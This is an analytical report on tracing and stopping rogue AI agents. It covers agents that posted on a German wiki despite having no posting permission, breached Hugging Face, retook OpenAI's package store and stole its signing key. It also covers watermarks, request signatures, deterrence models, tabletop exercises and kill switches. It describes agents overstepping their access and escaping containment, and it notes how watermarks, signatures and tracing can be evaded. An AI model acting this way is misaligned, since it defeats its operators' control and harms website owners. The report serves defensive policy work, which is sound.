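Part of this disagreement is about what to call the agents' actions. Posting on a wiki that anyone may edit is not a break-in, even if the operator has forbidden its agents to post anywhere. Trying to run hostile code on the site would be an attempted attack, even if it failed. Discussing such code falls somewhere between the two. The wiki's server logs might show whether an agent tried to run the code, but outsiders cannot see what the agent thought it was doing.

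Only OpenAI's internal logs could show what instructions the agents received, whether they recognised that posting was forbidden, and who stopped them. The logs would also show what OpenAI was testing, which news reports disagree about. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably measuring the agents' hacking abilities, whereas SiliconANGLE and dpa-AFX describe web research. The messages contain research questions, which supports the second account. If that account is right, agents looked for weaknesses in a website although their task did not call for it, which would be more worrying than the same behaviour in a hacking test.

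Outsiders must rely on the company for these logs. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set the terms of the review. Krueger, the AI safety researcher, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. The logs may also become less informative. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

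### Following the agents to other sites

The published data from DseWiki helped volunteers find the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of Swarmchasers, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and phrases the swarm had used. Swarmchasers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, who matched text, user names and obscure questions, such as queries about cancer rates in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to put the number above ten.

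Matching text can show that messages on two sites belong together, but it does not identify the operator of either. It is also more convincing for messages posted before 4 September, because anyone could copy the agents' phrases once the report was public. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and Axios reported that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. This fits Lindsay's argument, since investigators quickly attributed the site with about 17,000 posts but struggled with those with only a few. But the agents were not trying hard to hide who ran them, so the pattern may not hold for a careful attacker.

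Some traces pointed to people who may have had nothing to do with the agents. Fortune (2026) describes a public log at Vanderbilt University that recorded the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key. It quotes a warning that almost anyone could obtain such keys and that some holders guarded them badly. An investigator who assumed the key's owner was the operator could easily have accused the wrong person.

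The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) shows that tracing AI activity is hard even for a victim with far more resources than a hobbyist wiki. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found test edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. It believes OpenAI operated the agents responsible but does not explain how it reached that view, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Bots already produced 65 per cent of the foundation's most resource-consuming traffic in 2025, so one company's agents do not stand out.

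The foundation also says that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings with the foundation but had not verified that link. Even if OpenAI's agents sent all the requests attributed to them, someone would still have to show that those requests, rather than other bot traffic, caused the outage.

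### Identifiers, signatures and customer checks

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that names its operator. It would save victims much of this effort. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, and to let those owners choose how agents use their sites. But a plain label is easy to copy or omit, as the user names on DseWiki showed.

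A signed request is much harder to forge. The operator creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the request's contents and the time. The website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can practically produce a valid signature without the private key, and including the time prevents someone from reusing an old request. The signature shows that the sender had the key, but not which model chose the action or whether any person wanted it.

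An agent that signs its own requests may be able to omit the signature. It is safer for the operator to sign all traffic at the gateway its agents use to reach the internet. Satter and Seetharaman report that the DseWiki agents had permission to read the web but not to post, and that they used quirks of older sites to make edits anyway. A signing gateway would probably have signed those edits too, and the moderator could have identified OpenAI in June. It would not have signed the traffic of agents that reached the internet by another route, as some did through OpenAI's package store.

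Websites cannot refuse all unsigned requests, because people's browsers do not sign theirs. Signatures can therefore identify operators who want to be identifiable, but a missing signature proves almost nothing about who sent a request.

When an agent carries no identifier, a cloud provider that checks its customers' identities, as banks do, can still link an IP address at a particular time to a named customer. In the DseWiki case, Microsoft could in principle have identified the customer behind the Azure addresses without asking OpenAI. Victims usually need the provider's cooperation or a court order to get such records. Identity checks also vary in quality. A criminal can use a false identity or rent through a reseller, and AI models are getting better at passing the checks, a task AISI includes in its self-replication tests.

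### Watermarks and model fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. Language models write one token at a time, usually with several reasonable choices for the next. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting how many tokens come from the favoured half.

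Text without the watermark should contain about 50 per cent favoured tokens. Suppose a watermarked message of 200 tokens contains 140, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, so 140 is more than five standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in 10 million messages. In a message of only 20 tokens, the same share would be 14 favoured tokens. About one in 17 unwatermarked messages of that length would contain at least 14, which is far too many to support an accusation.

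Watermarks are least reliable for the short messages and commands that agents often produce. Investigators could combine many short messages, but only if they already had good reason to think the messages shared a source. Watermarks are also weaker in computer code and factual answers, which leave the model little choice of words. Another model can often remove a watermark by rewording the text, and someone who studies enough watermarked output may learn to imitate the watermark.

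Investigators can also try to recognise a model without a watermark. They collect samples from many known models and train a program to tell them apart by word choice, formatting and typical errors. If they can talk to the suspect agent, they can ask it prepared questions and compare its answers with those of each candidate model. These methods can work well in laboratory tests, where the true model is among the candidates and nobody has altered it. They are less reliable when an operator has retrained the model or given it unusual instructions. A model trained on another's output may also resemble it, so investigators could mistake an open-weight model for a closed one. They should therefore use a match to decide which developer to ask for logs, not as the main evidence against anyone.

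| Aid | With an open-weight model | With a stolen account | With an uncooperative provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | The person running the model decides whether to sign | The signature points to the account's rightful owner | Victims may have no reliable way to learn who holds a key |
| Customer checks | They work on rented machines, but not on hijacked or privately owned ones | The records lead to the rightful owner, who may still help to trace the thief | Nobody links the address to a customer |
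| Watermarks | The user can switch the watermark off | The watermark can identify the model, but not the thief | The developer may refuse to share the key or check the text |
| Fingerprints | They may identify the model, but anyone could be running it | They can identify the model, but not the thief | Investigators can still analyse the text, but cannot confirm the result from logs |

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines avoids most of these tracing aids. Investigators then have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as payments, the choice of targets and any instructions they find on a captured machine.

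### Less personal style, and sometimes no one who gave the order

Investigators identify the people behind ordinary cyberattacks partly by their habits. Programmers reuse their own code, repeat spelling mistakes, prefer certain tools and tend to work during the day in their own time zone. Investigators can recognise a group that has kept its habits for years, even when it hides its machines.

Much of this evidence disappears when an AI model does the work. Unrelated criminals who use the same model may produce similar code, and a single criminal may have it write different code for every victim. Agents work at all hours, so the timing of their activity may not reveal the operator's time zone. An attacker can also easily plant a false clue by having a model write comments in another country's language. The model's own style remains, but millions of people may use the same model.

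An operator's denial is now weaker evidence that it was not involved. OpenAI could honestly have denied any involvement in the Hugging Face breach until it discovered its own role.

An AI agent may do something that nobody ordered. Von Arx thinks it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted its agents to post on DseWiki. If she is right, an investigator looking for the person who ordered the edits would find only staff who had set up a research test. Even if nobody chose the outcome, people chose the agents' goal and decided what they could access. It is more useful to identify those people, along with anyone who could see what the agents were doing or could have stopped them.

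### Responsibility when nobody gave the order

Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other wikis that the agents used, told Satter and Seetharaman that responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind it" and not with the machine. Much of the law already assigns responsibility this way. In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm, but not that the defendant intended it.

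The clearest case is a developer that also runs the agents, as OpenAI did. An OpenAI team had found agents with forbidden internet access by about 26 May, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the posts in June. A lawsuit over DseWiki might still achieve little, because the known harm is mainly the hours the site's operator spent cleaning up. The Wikimedia outage might be a larger loss, but the foundation would have to prove what caused it.

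Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured party must still prove the rest of the case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it probably would not apply to a model that escapes from an internal test before release.

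Criminal law fits these cases less well, because hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access without permission. A company whose agents break into a system without being told to may have been careless but not committed the offence. Governments could create new offences to cover such cases. The BBC's *Australia considers criminal penalties for rogue AI in wake of OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that Australia was considering criminal penalties after an OpenAI agent hacked government websites, and that it planned a regulator for AI safety.

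When a customer deploys another company's model, responsibility depends on what each party contributed. Howard-Jones gives the example of an agent that hacks a bank to find its user's balance. The user's request was harmless, so most of the blame would fall on the companies that built and supplied the agent. A user who had removed the agent's safeguards or ignored earlier warnings would have a much weaker defence.

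A host, such as a cloud provider, often does not know what its customers' programs are doing. European Union law generally protects hosting services from liability for illegal material that users store, but only if they act promptly once they know of it. The exact rules for an AI agent running on a rented server may differ, but under the same principle, a victim who has identified only the machines could notify the host, which could then no longer plead ignorance.

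A state can also be responsible for an attack it did not specifically order. If a government builds and releases a "dead hand" agent that later attacks on its own, the decision to do so would be a strong basis for holding the state responsible.

Mandatory incident reporting can provide evidence that victims would struggle to obtain. Nolan explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious, whereas no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but would not say when. If the incident counted as serious and the 15 days began with the visits of 21 June, the deadline would have been 6 July, about two months before the public learned of the incident. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary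 scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

Reporting duties and liability rules help little if investigators cannot find anyone they apply to. When someone launches an open-weight model that spreads across hijacked machines, the model's developer may have no record of it, and the machines' owners are themselves victims. Whoever launched it would be liable in most legal systems, but the victims could recover nothing until someone found that person.

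## Choosing a response while the source is uncertain

A government whose power stations are failing under attack may have to act within hours, when it has several suspects and little proof, whereas a court can wait until investigators have found the attacker.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might make such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

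The game opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, a briefing attributes the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

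During the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

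The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. If the United States sent forces towards Taiwan, China would have little reason to open its networks to American investigators, and might see any request to do so as an attempt to spy. Cooperation is also risky, because telling China which American systems are failing would help it if it were the attacker. But a government can stop sharing information within a day, whereas it cannot easily undo a mobilisation once the other side has begun to respond.

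Players also looked for no-regret responses, which would be worth taking whoever was behind the attack. They named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

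The players lacked much of the information they needed to go further. Players in every run doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled machinery. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

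An exercise like this can reveal missing plans, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or how a real government would behave. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one group had only one official. RAND chose the scenario to explore a loss of control over AI. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players never found out whether it would cooperate. They also couldn't use any of the capabilities they asked for, which RAND hopes to include in later runs.

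The game simplifies the players' task most in its second half, when they learn the source from the briefing. Real officials would get a probability, and their own agencies might disagree about it. In July 2026 it took nine days to trace the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI, even though OpenAI owned the machines its agents ran on and both companies were willing to talk.

### Deterrence when the defender may blame the wrong party

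Governments would rather deter an attack than respond to one, but a threat of retaliation is weaker if the attacker expects someone else to get the blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models the consequences mathematically.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, selected at random, gets a chance to attack, and it compares the benefit with the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all the evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. She gains if she retaliates against the guilty party and loses if she retaliates against an innocent one.

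The signal is noisy, so the defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. She may fail to detect an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its nuclear centrifuges. She may respond to a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian attack that was actually a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. Or she may identify the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

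The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose the evidence points to the true attacker 80 per cent of the time, and there are two suspects, countries A and B. If they attack equally often, evidence against B is right 80 per cent of the time. If A begins to attack four times as often as B, some of A's many attacks will look like B's, and evidence against B will be right only half the time:

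(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 50 per cent

A defender who requires 75 per cent confidence will stop retaliating against B. B can then attack more freely, although its abilities and the quality of the evidence have not changed. This effect is limited because B becomes more suspect again as it attacks more.

Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating first against Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity. Attackers can also exploit a rival's bad reputation. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

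### When better attribution weakens deterrence

One might expect any improvement in the evidence to strengthen deterrence, but in the model some improvements backfire.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| The defender detects more attacks and identifies their authors correctly | Stronger |
| The defender has fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| The defender detects more attacks of every kind and is as good as before at telling attackers apart | Stronger |
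| The defender misses an attack that she would otherwise have detected without enough proof to punish its author | Stronger |
| The defender detects more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can be weaker |
| The defender gets better proof in cases where she would already have retaliated | Can be weaker |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the fifth row with an invented example. Israel and Saudi Arabia may each attack Iran, which retaliates if it is at least 75 per cent sure who is responsible. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, while half of the detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore Israeli 76 per cent of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi,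 so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but these look Saudi. Only 38 per cent of the attacks that look Saudi now come from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts to attack at every opportunity. Many of these extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt from 76 to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, even though Iran now detects more attacks.

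Better evidence can also backfire by making its absence look like a sign of innocence. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding it in an attack would show that North Korea was responsible, but not finding it would now make North Korea seem less likely to be responsible. The United States may then hesitate to punish attacks it would once have punished, and North Korea can exploit that hesitation. Digital signatures on AI agents' requests could have the same effect if investigators began to treat a missing signature as a sign that the operator was innocent.

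These results depend on the attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is and on the defender deciding each case afresh, so they don't mean that governments should avoid learning more. A defender does better by committing to a policy in advance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

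### An attacker with nothing to lose

Every attacker in the model would rather avoid retaliation. A rogue AI system may not care, in which case the threat has no effect on it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender who can also signal how strongly she can retaliate, and finds that signalling sometimes deters the attacker. This also works only if the attacker pays attention to the signal and fears retaliation.

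An AI system with a goal might want to avoid shutdown, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. But a government cannot deter a rogue system by threatening shutdown if it intends to shut the system down however it behaves. To bargain with the system, the government would have to leave it running and trust it to keep its side of the agreement. The RAND players could not bargain at all, because the agents in the game did not communicate.

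The model also assumes that the defender knows who all the potential attackers are. A rogue AI adds a new suspect that attacks regardless of the consequences, which could embolden states too. Suppose one country launches 19 out of every 20 attacks on power grids, so investigators can be 95 per cent sure that it is responsible for any given attack. If rogue agents then launch 19 similar-looking attacks for every 20 of the original ones, the country's share falls to 19 out of 39, or 49 per cent. It can now blame an AI and attack with much less fear of retaliation. The same would happen if leaders believed that rogue agents were common, even if there were none.

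Retaliation can still have some value when the attacker is an AI system. Baliga and colleagues mention that retaliation may disrupt an attack in progress, and this would be the main reason to act against the system's servers. The defender would then have to judge an action by how much of the system it stopped.

### Deterring developers and hosts

A government can deter an AI developer even when it cannot deter the AI itself, because the developer can lose money, customers and its right to operate. The penalty has to make neglecting precautions worse for the developer than taking them, since the developer chose its precautions but usually did not choose the attack.

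Suppose better containment would cost a company $20 million and reduce the chance of a serious escape from 10 to 2 per cent. If the company considers only its own costs, it will pay for the containment when:

0.08 × chance that investigators trace the escape to the company × penalty > $20 million

The penalty has to exceed $250 million if investigators always succeed, and $500 million if they succeed half the time. Higher penalties can therefore make up for weak attribution, but only up to the most the company could pay.

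High penalties also give a company a reason to hide an incident. OpenAI's admission was the best evidence of who operated the agents on the German wiki, and a developer's help may be essential in finding copies that are still running. A law could reduce this problem by setting a much lower penalty for companies that report promptly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose risks. An employee who speaks out can raise the chance of tracing an escape even if technical methods don't improve.

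Careless developers, like states, can escape blame when there is a more obvious suspect. If one company has caused most of the known incidents, investigators will suspect it first, and the others face less risk of being blamed. Investigators should therefore check the logs of every developer whose models fit the evidence.

Cloud providers are harder to deter from carelessness, though a government can penalise one that ignores a warning. Neither approach helps much against an open-weight model running on hijacked machines, and punishing a developer does not stop its agents once they have spread.

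### How sure a government should be before it retaliates

A simple calculation shows how much confidence retaliation requires. Let G be the gain from retaliating against the right party, L the loss from retaliating against the wrong one, and c the probability that the suspect is guilty. Then:

expected result = c × G − (1 − c) × L

Retaliation has a positive expected value when c, the probability that the attribution is correct, is greater than L ÷ (L + G), where L is the loss from wrongful retaliation and G is the gain from correct retaliation. If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90 per cent. The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model follows the same rule.

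The confidence required before acting depends on the response as well as on the suspect. The ratios in this table are invented, but they illustrate how widely that confidence can vary.

| Response | Loss if wrong, as a multiple of the gain if right | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a suspicious cloud account for a day | ¼ | 20% |
| Impose economic sanctions | 3 | 75% |
| Disable another country's servers | 9 | 90% |
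| Launch a military strike on a nuclear power | 99 | 99% |

A government may therefore have enough evidence to close an account but far too little to attack the country where the account holder lives. The confidence must also apply to the whole chain of reasoning. In an earlier example, a defender was 95 per cent sure which machine an attack came from but only 68 per cent sure who had launched the agent. With a gain of 10 units and a loss of 90, retaliating at 68 per cent confidence would give:

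0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 90 = −22

Officials can also be overconfident. If the conclusions they call 90 per cent certain are right only 80 per cent of the time, acting on them loses 10 units on average. Governments can check for this by recording officials' estimates and comparing them with what investigators later establish, though major cyberattacks may be too rare to give a quick answer.

### How no-regret measures buy time

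Leaders are under more pressure to retaliate early if the attack is still doing damage. The RAND players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A no-regret measure can relieve that pressure by making it less harmful to wait.

Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage a day, and retaliating against the right country would stop it at once. Investigators need eight more days to be sure who is responsible. If the government retaliates today and is right, it prevents 80 units of damage. If it is wrong, it loses 90 units and the attack continues. At 60 per cent confidence, the advantage of acting today over waiting is:

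0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 90 = +12

The calculation favours retaliation, even though there is a 40 per cent chance of hitting an innocent country. Now suppose the government first disconnects the systems under attack, which cuts the damage to 1 unit a day. Acting today would then prevent only 8 units of damage:

0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 90 ≈ −31

Waiting is now much better, and it remains the better choice until the government is about 92 per cent sure. Waiting keeps the benefits of deterrence because the government can still retaliate after the investigation.

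The disconnection prevents 72 units of damage over the eight days, whoever is responsible, so it is worth doing if it causes less harm than that. By this test, the measures the RAND players named are not equally safe. Stronger defences for hospitals and power stations are useful against any attacker. Isolating a data centre cuts off all its customers, which may include a hospital, and if the attacker's aim was to cause disruption, the defender has added to it. Planning to neutralise dangerous robots does little harm, but carrying out the plan could do a great deal. Visible steps to protect military command systems might look to a rival like preparation for war.

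In July, Hugging Face locked out the intruders a week before it learned whose agents they were. If it had retaliated during that week, it might easily have attacked the owner of the outside machine they were working through.

### Preparation that works against any source

Many no-regret measures require advance preparation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of the economy. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to correct errors. Jackson therefore wants firms, infrastructure operators and governments to plan for recovery as well as prevention. The same preparation helps after a hostile attack, a rogue AI or an ordinary software fault.

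Segmentation means dividing a network into parts with separate login details and few connections between them. Suppose an intruder enters one of 20 segments, each containing 50 machines, and each attempt to break into another segment has a 20 per cent chance of success. After one attempt on each, the intruder would control an average of 4.8 segments, or 240 machines instead of 1,000. But AI agents can keep trying, and with ten independent attempts on each segment, the average rises to about 18 segments. Segmentation therefore mainly slows an intruder down, and the defender has to use that time; Hugging Face had less than 13 hours in July.

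Manual backups keep essential services running after a disconnection. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers travelled to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, long before governments agreed on who was responsible. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. It would be much harder for a utility that has replaced both with automation.

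Recovery also requires clean copies of software and data, stored where an intruder cannot alter them. How long an organisation keeps its copies matters as much as how often it makes them. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, so if a company keeps only the last seven daily copies, in more than half of cases the intruder would have entered before the oldest copy was made. The organisation should test its recovery by rebuilding a system from scratch, including new passwords and keys. Leftover keys helped agents retake OpenAI's package store after the company had rebuilt it.

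### Who may act, and when

Technical preparation helps little if nobody knows who may order a shutdown. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks, and governments relied largely on the developers' own tests and monitoring to detect them. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

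A year later, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced the same problem in a simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises organised by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, to launch large-scale cyberattacks.

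The American players had argued about who was attacking. The Europeans knew which model the criminals were using, but debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also had to rely on FlowGPT's developer for information about the model's risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared. Knowing which model the criminals had been using did not solve the problem, because they now had an alternative that no company could withdraw, and the government lost the influence it had over the attacks through FlowGPT's developer.

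The European players wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. A useful threshold would depend on effects that officials can see early, such as the number of hospitals affected or how fast an attack is spreading, since identifying the attacker may take weeks. For example, a law might let a national cybersecurity agency isolate a data centre for 24 hours after attacks disrupt three hospitals, but require a minister's approval for any extension. The time limit would reduce the harm from a false alarm and give the agency less reason to hesitate.

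Players also wanted independent experts who could assess a model, and a review of which infrastructure was most exposed. They found specific advice to the organisations at greatest risk more useful than a broad public warning. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. These exercises have many of the same limits as RAND's American ones, but officials in a different scenario also found that they lacked independent information and a plan.

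### The US–China incident channel

All four American groups considered cooperation with China vital against a rogue AI and wanted a back channel in place before a crisis. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one, after a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

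Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the talks before the summit covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In both cases, one government might wrongly blame the other. But the White House document did not specify who would run the US-China incident channel or which incidents would justify using it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

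Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military action unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides keep to it, this agreement would rule out large-scale automatic retaliation, but a human could still retaliate on weak evidence.

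The channel also needs a threshold for sending an alert, and experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach might have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Technical staff could exchange minor alerts routinely and involve political leaders only in grave cases. Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it can warn the other.

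A guilty government can also use the channel to lie. Suppose the United States is 70 per cent sure that China is behind an attack, and China replies that a rogue AI is responsible. If an innocent government would always say this and a guilty one would say it 95 per cent of the time, American confidence in China's guilt falls only to 69 per cent. Now suppose China offers to let American investigators examine the servers involved. If an innocent government would do this 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one 5 per cent, that confidence falls to about 16 per cent.

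These figures are invented, but they suggest that the channel will be most useful if the two sides can exchange evidence that is hard to fake. But such evidence may also reveal a country's secrets or weaknesses, and the American players worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance to exchange only certain details, such as server addresses and samples of hostile code. These would often be enough to confirm that both countries were facing the same agents.

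Players in one of RAND's runs pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the channel would need equipment separate from public networks. Staff would also need a reliable way to confirm who is speaking, because an AI system that can imitate an official's voice could otherwise send a false alert.

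## Shutting down an AI system that runs in many places

A defender can stop an AI system at several levels, from one agent's session to the chips that run the model. Acting at a wider level stops more of the system, but also more work unrelated to the attack. Different parties control different levels, so a defender who wants to act at several at once may need help from rival companies or foreign governments.

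| Action | Who can take it | Speed after the decision | What else it stops | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a session | The user, the operator or the company running the model | Seconds | One task | The operator starts another session |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | Seconds to hours | Legitimate programs that use the same credentials | The agent has others or can make new ones |
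| Suspend an account | The model's developer or a cloud provider | Minutes | All the customer's work with that company | The agent has accounts elsewhere |
| Withdraw a model | The developer of a closed model | Hours to days | Every product that relies on the model | The weights are public, or someone has copied them |
| Cut off rented compute | Cloud providers | Minutes for one machine, days across many companies | Other programs on the same machines | The copies run on hijacked or privately owned machines |
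| Disable chips | A licensing authority, if the chips have such a control | As long as the current licence lasts | Everything that runs on those chips | The chips are too old to have the control, or someone has disabled it |

The speeds are rough estimates. They leave out the time needed to notice the attack and decide what to do, which is often much longer.

### From one session to a whole model

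Stopping a session does the least collateral damage. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft, can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of agents that customers have connected to the product, but criminals have no reason to connect theirs.

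Revoking credentials can stop an agent from reaching other people's systems without changing the model. OpenAI tried this on 5 July 2026, after agents had taken over its internal store of software packages. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC the next day. According to OpenAI, the agents regained access to the open internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, through a weakness the company had not known about. On 13 July, agents stole the store's signing key, which let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Revoking those credentials one by one would have achieved little until OpenAI replaced the key.

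Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs with that provider, including agents the defender has not found. This works well against an attacker who relies on a single account. If the attacker has stolen the account, suspending it also shuts down the rightful owner's business.

Only the developer can withdraw a closed model from everyone at once. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of the models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage and deleted the copies it found elsewhere. Withdrawing that model alone would not have protected the package store, because the agents that retook the store on 19 July ran on a different model.

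A withdrawal can be temporary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model that had failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

Broad pauses are disruptive even for a company that owns all the machines. Later in the year, OpenAI reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. Withdrawing a model already on sale would also disable the products customers have built on it. Customers that can switch to another model at short notice would suffer less, which would make it easier for the developer to withdraw the model.

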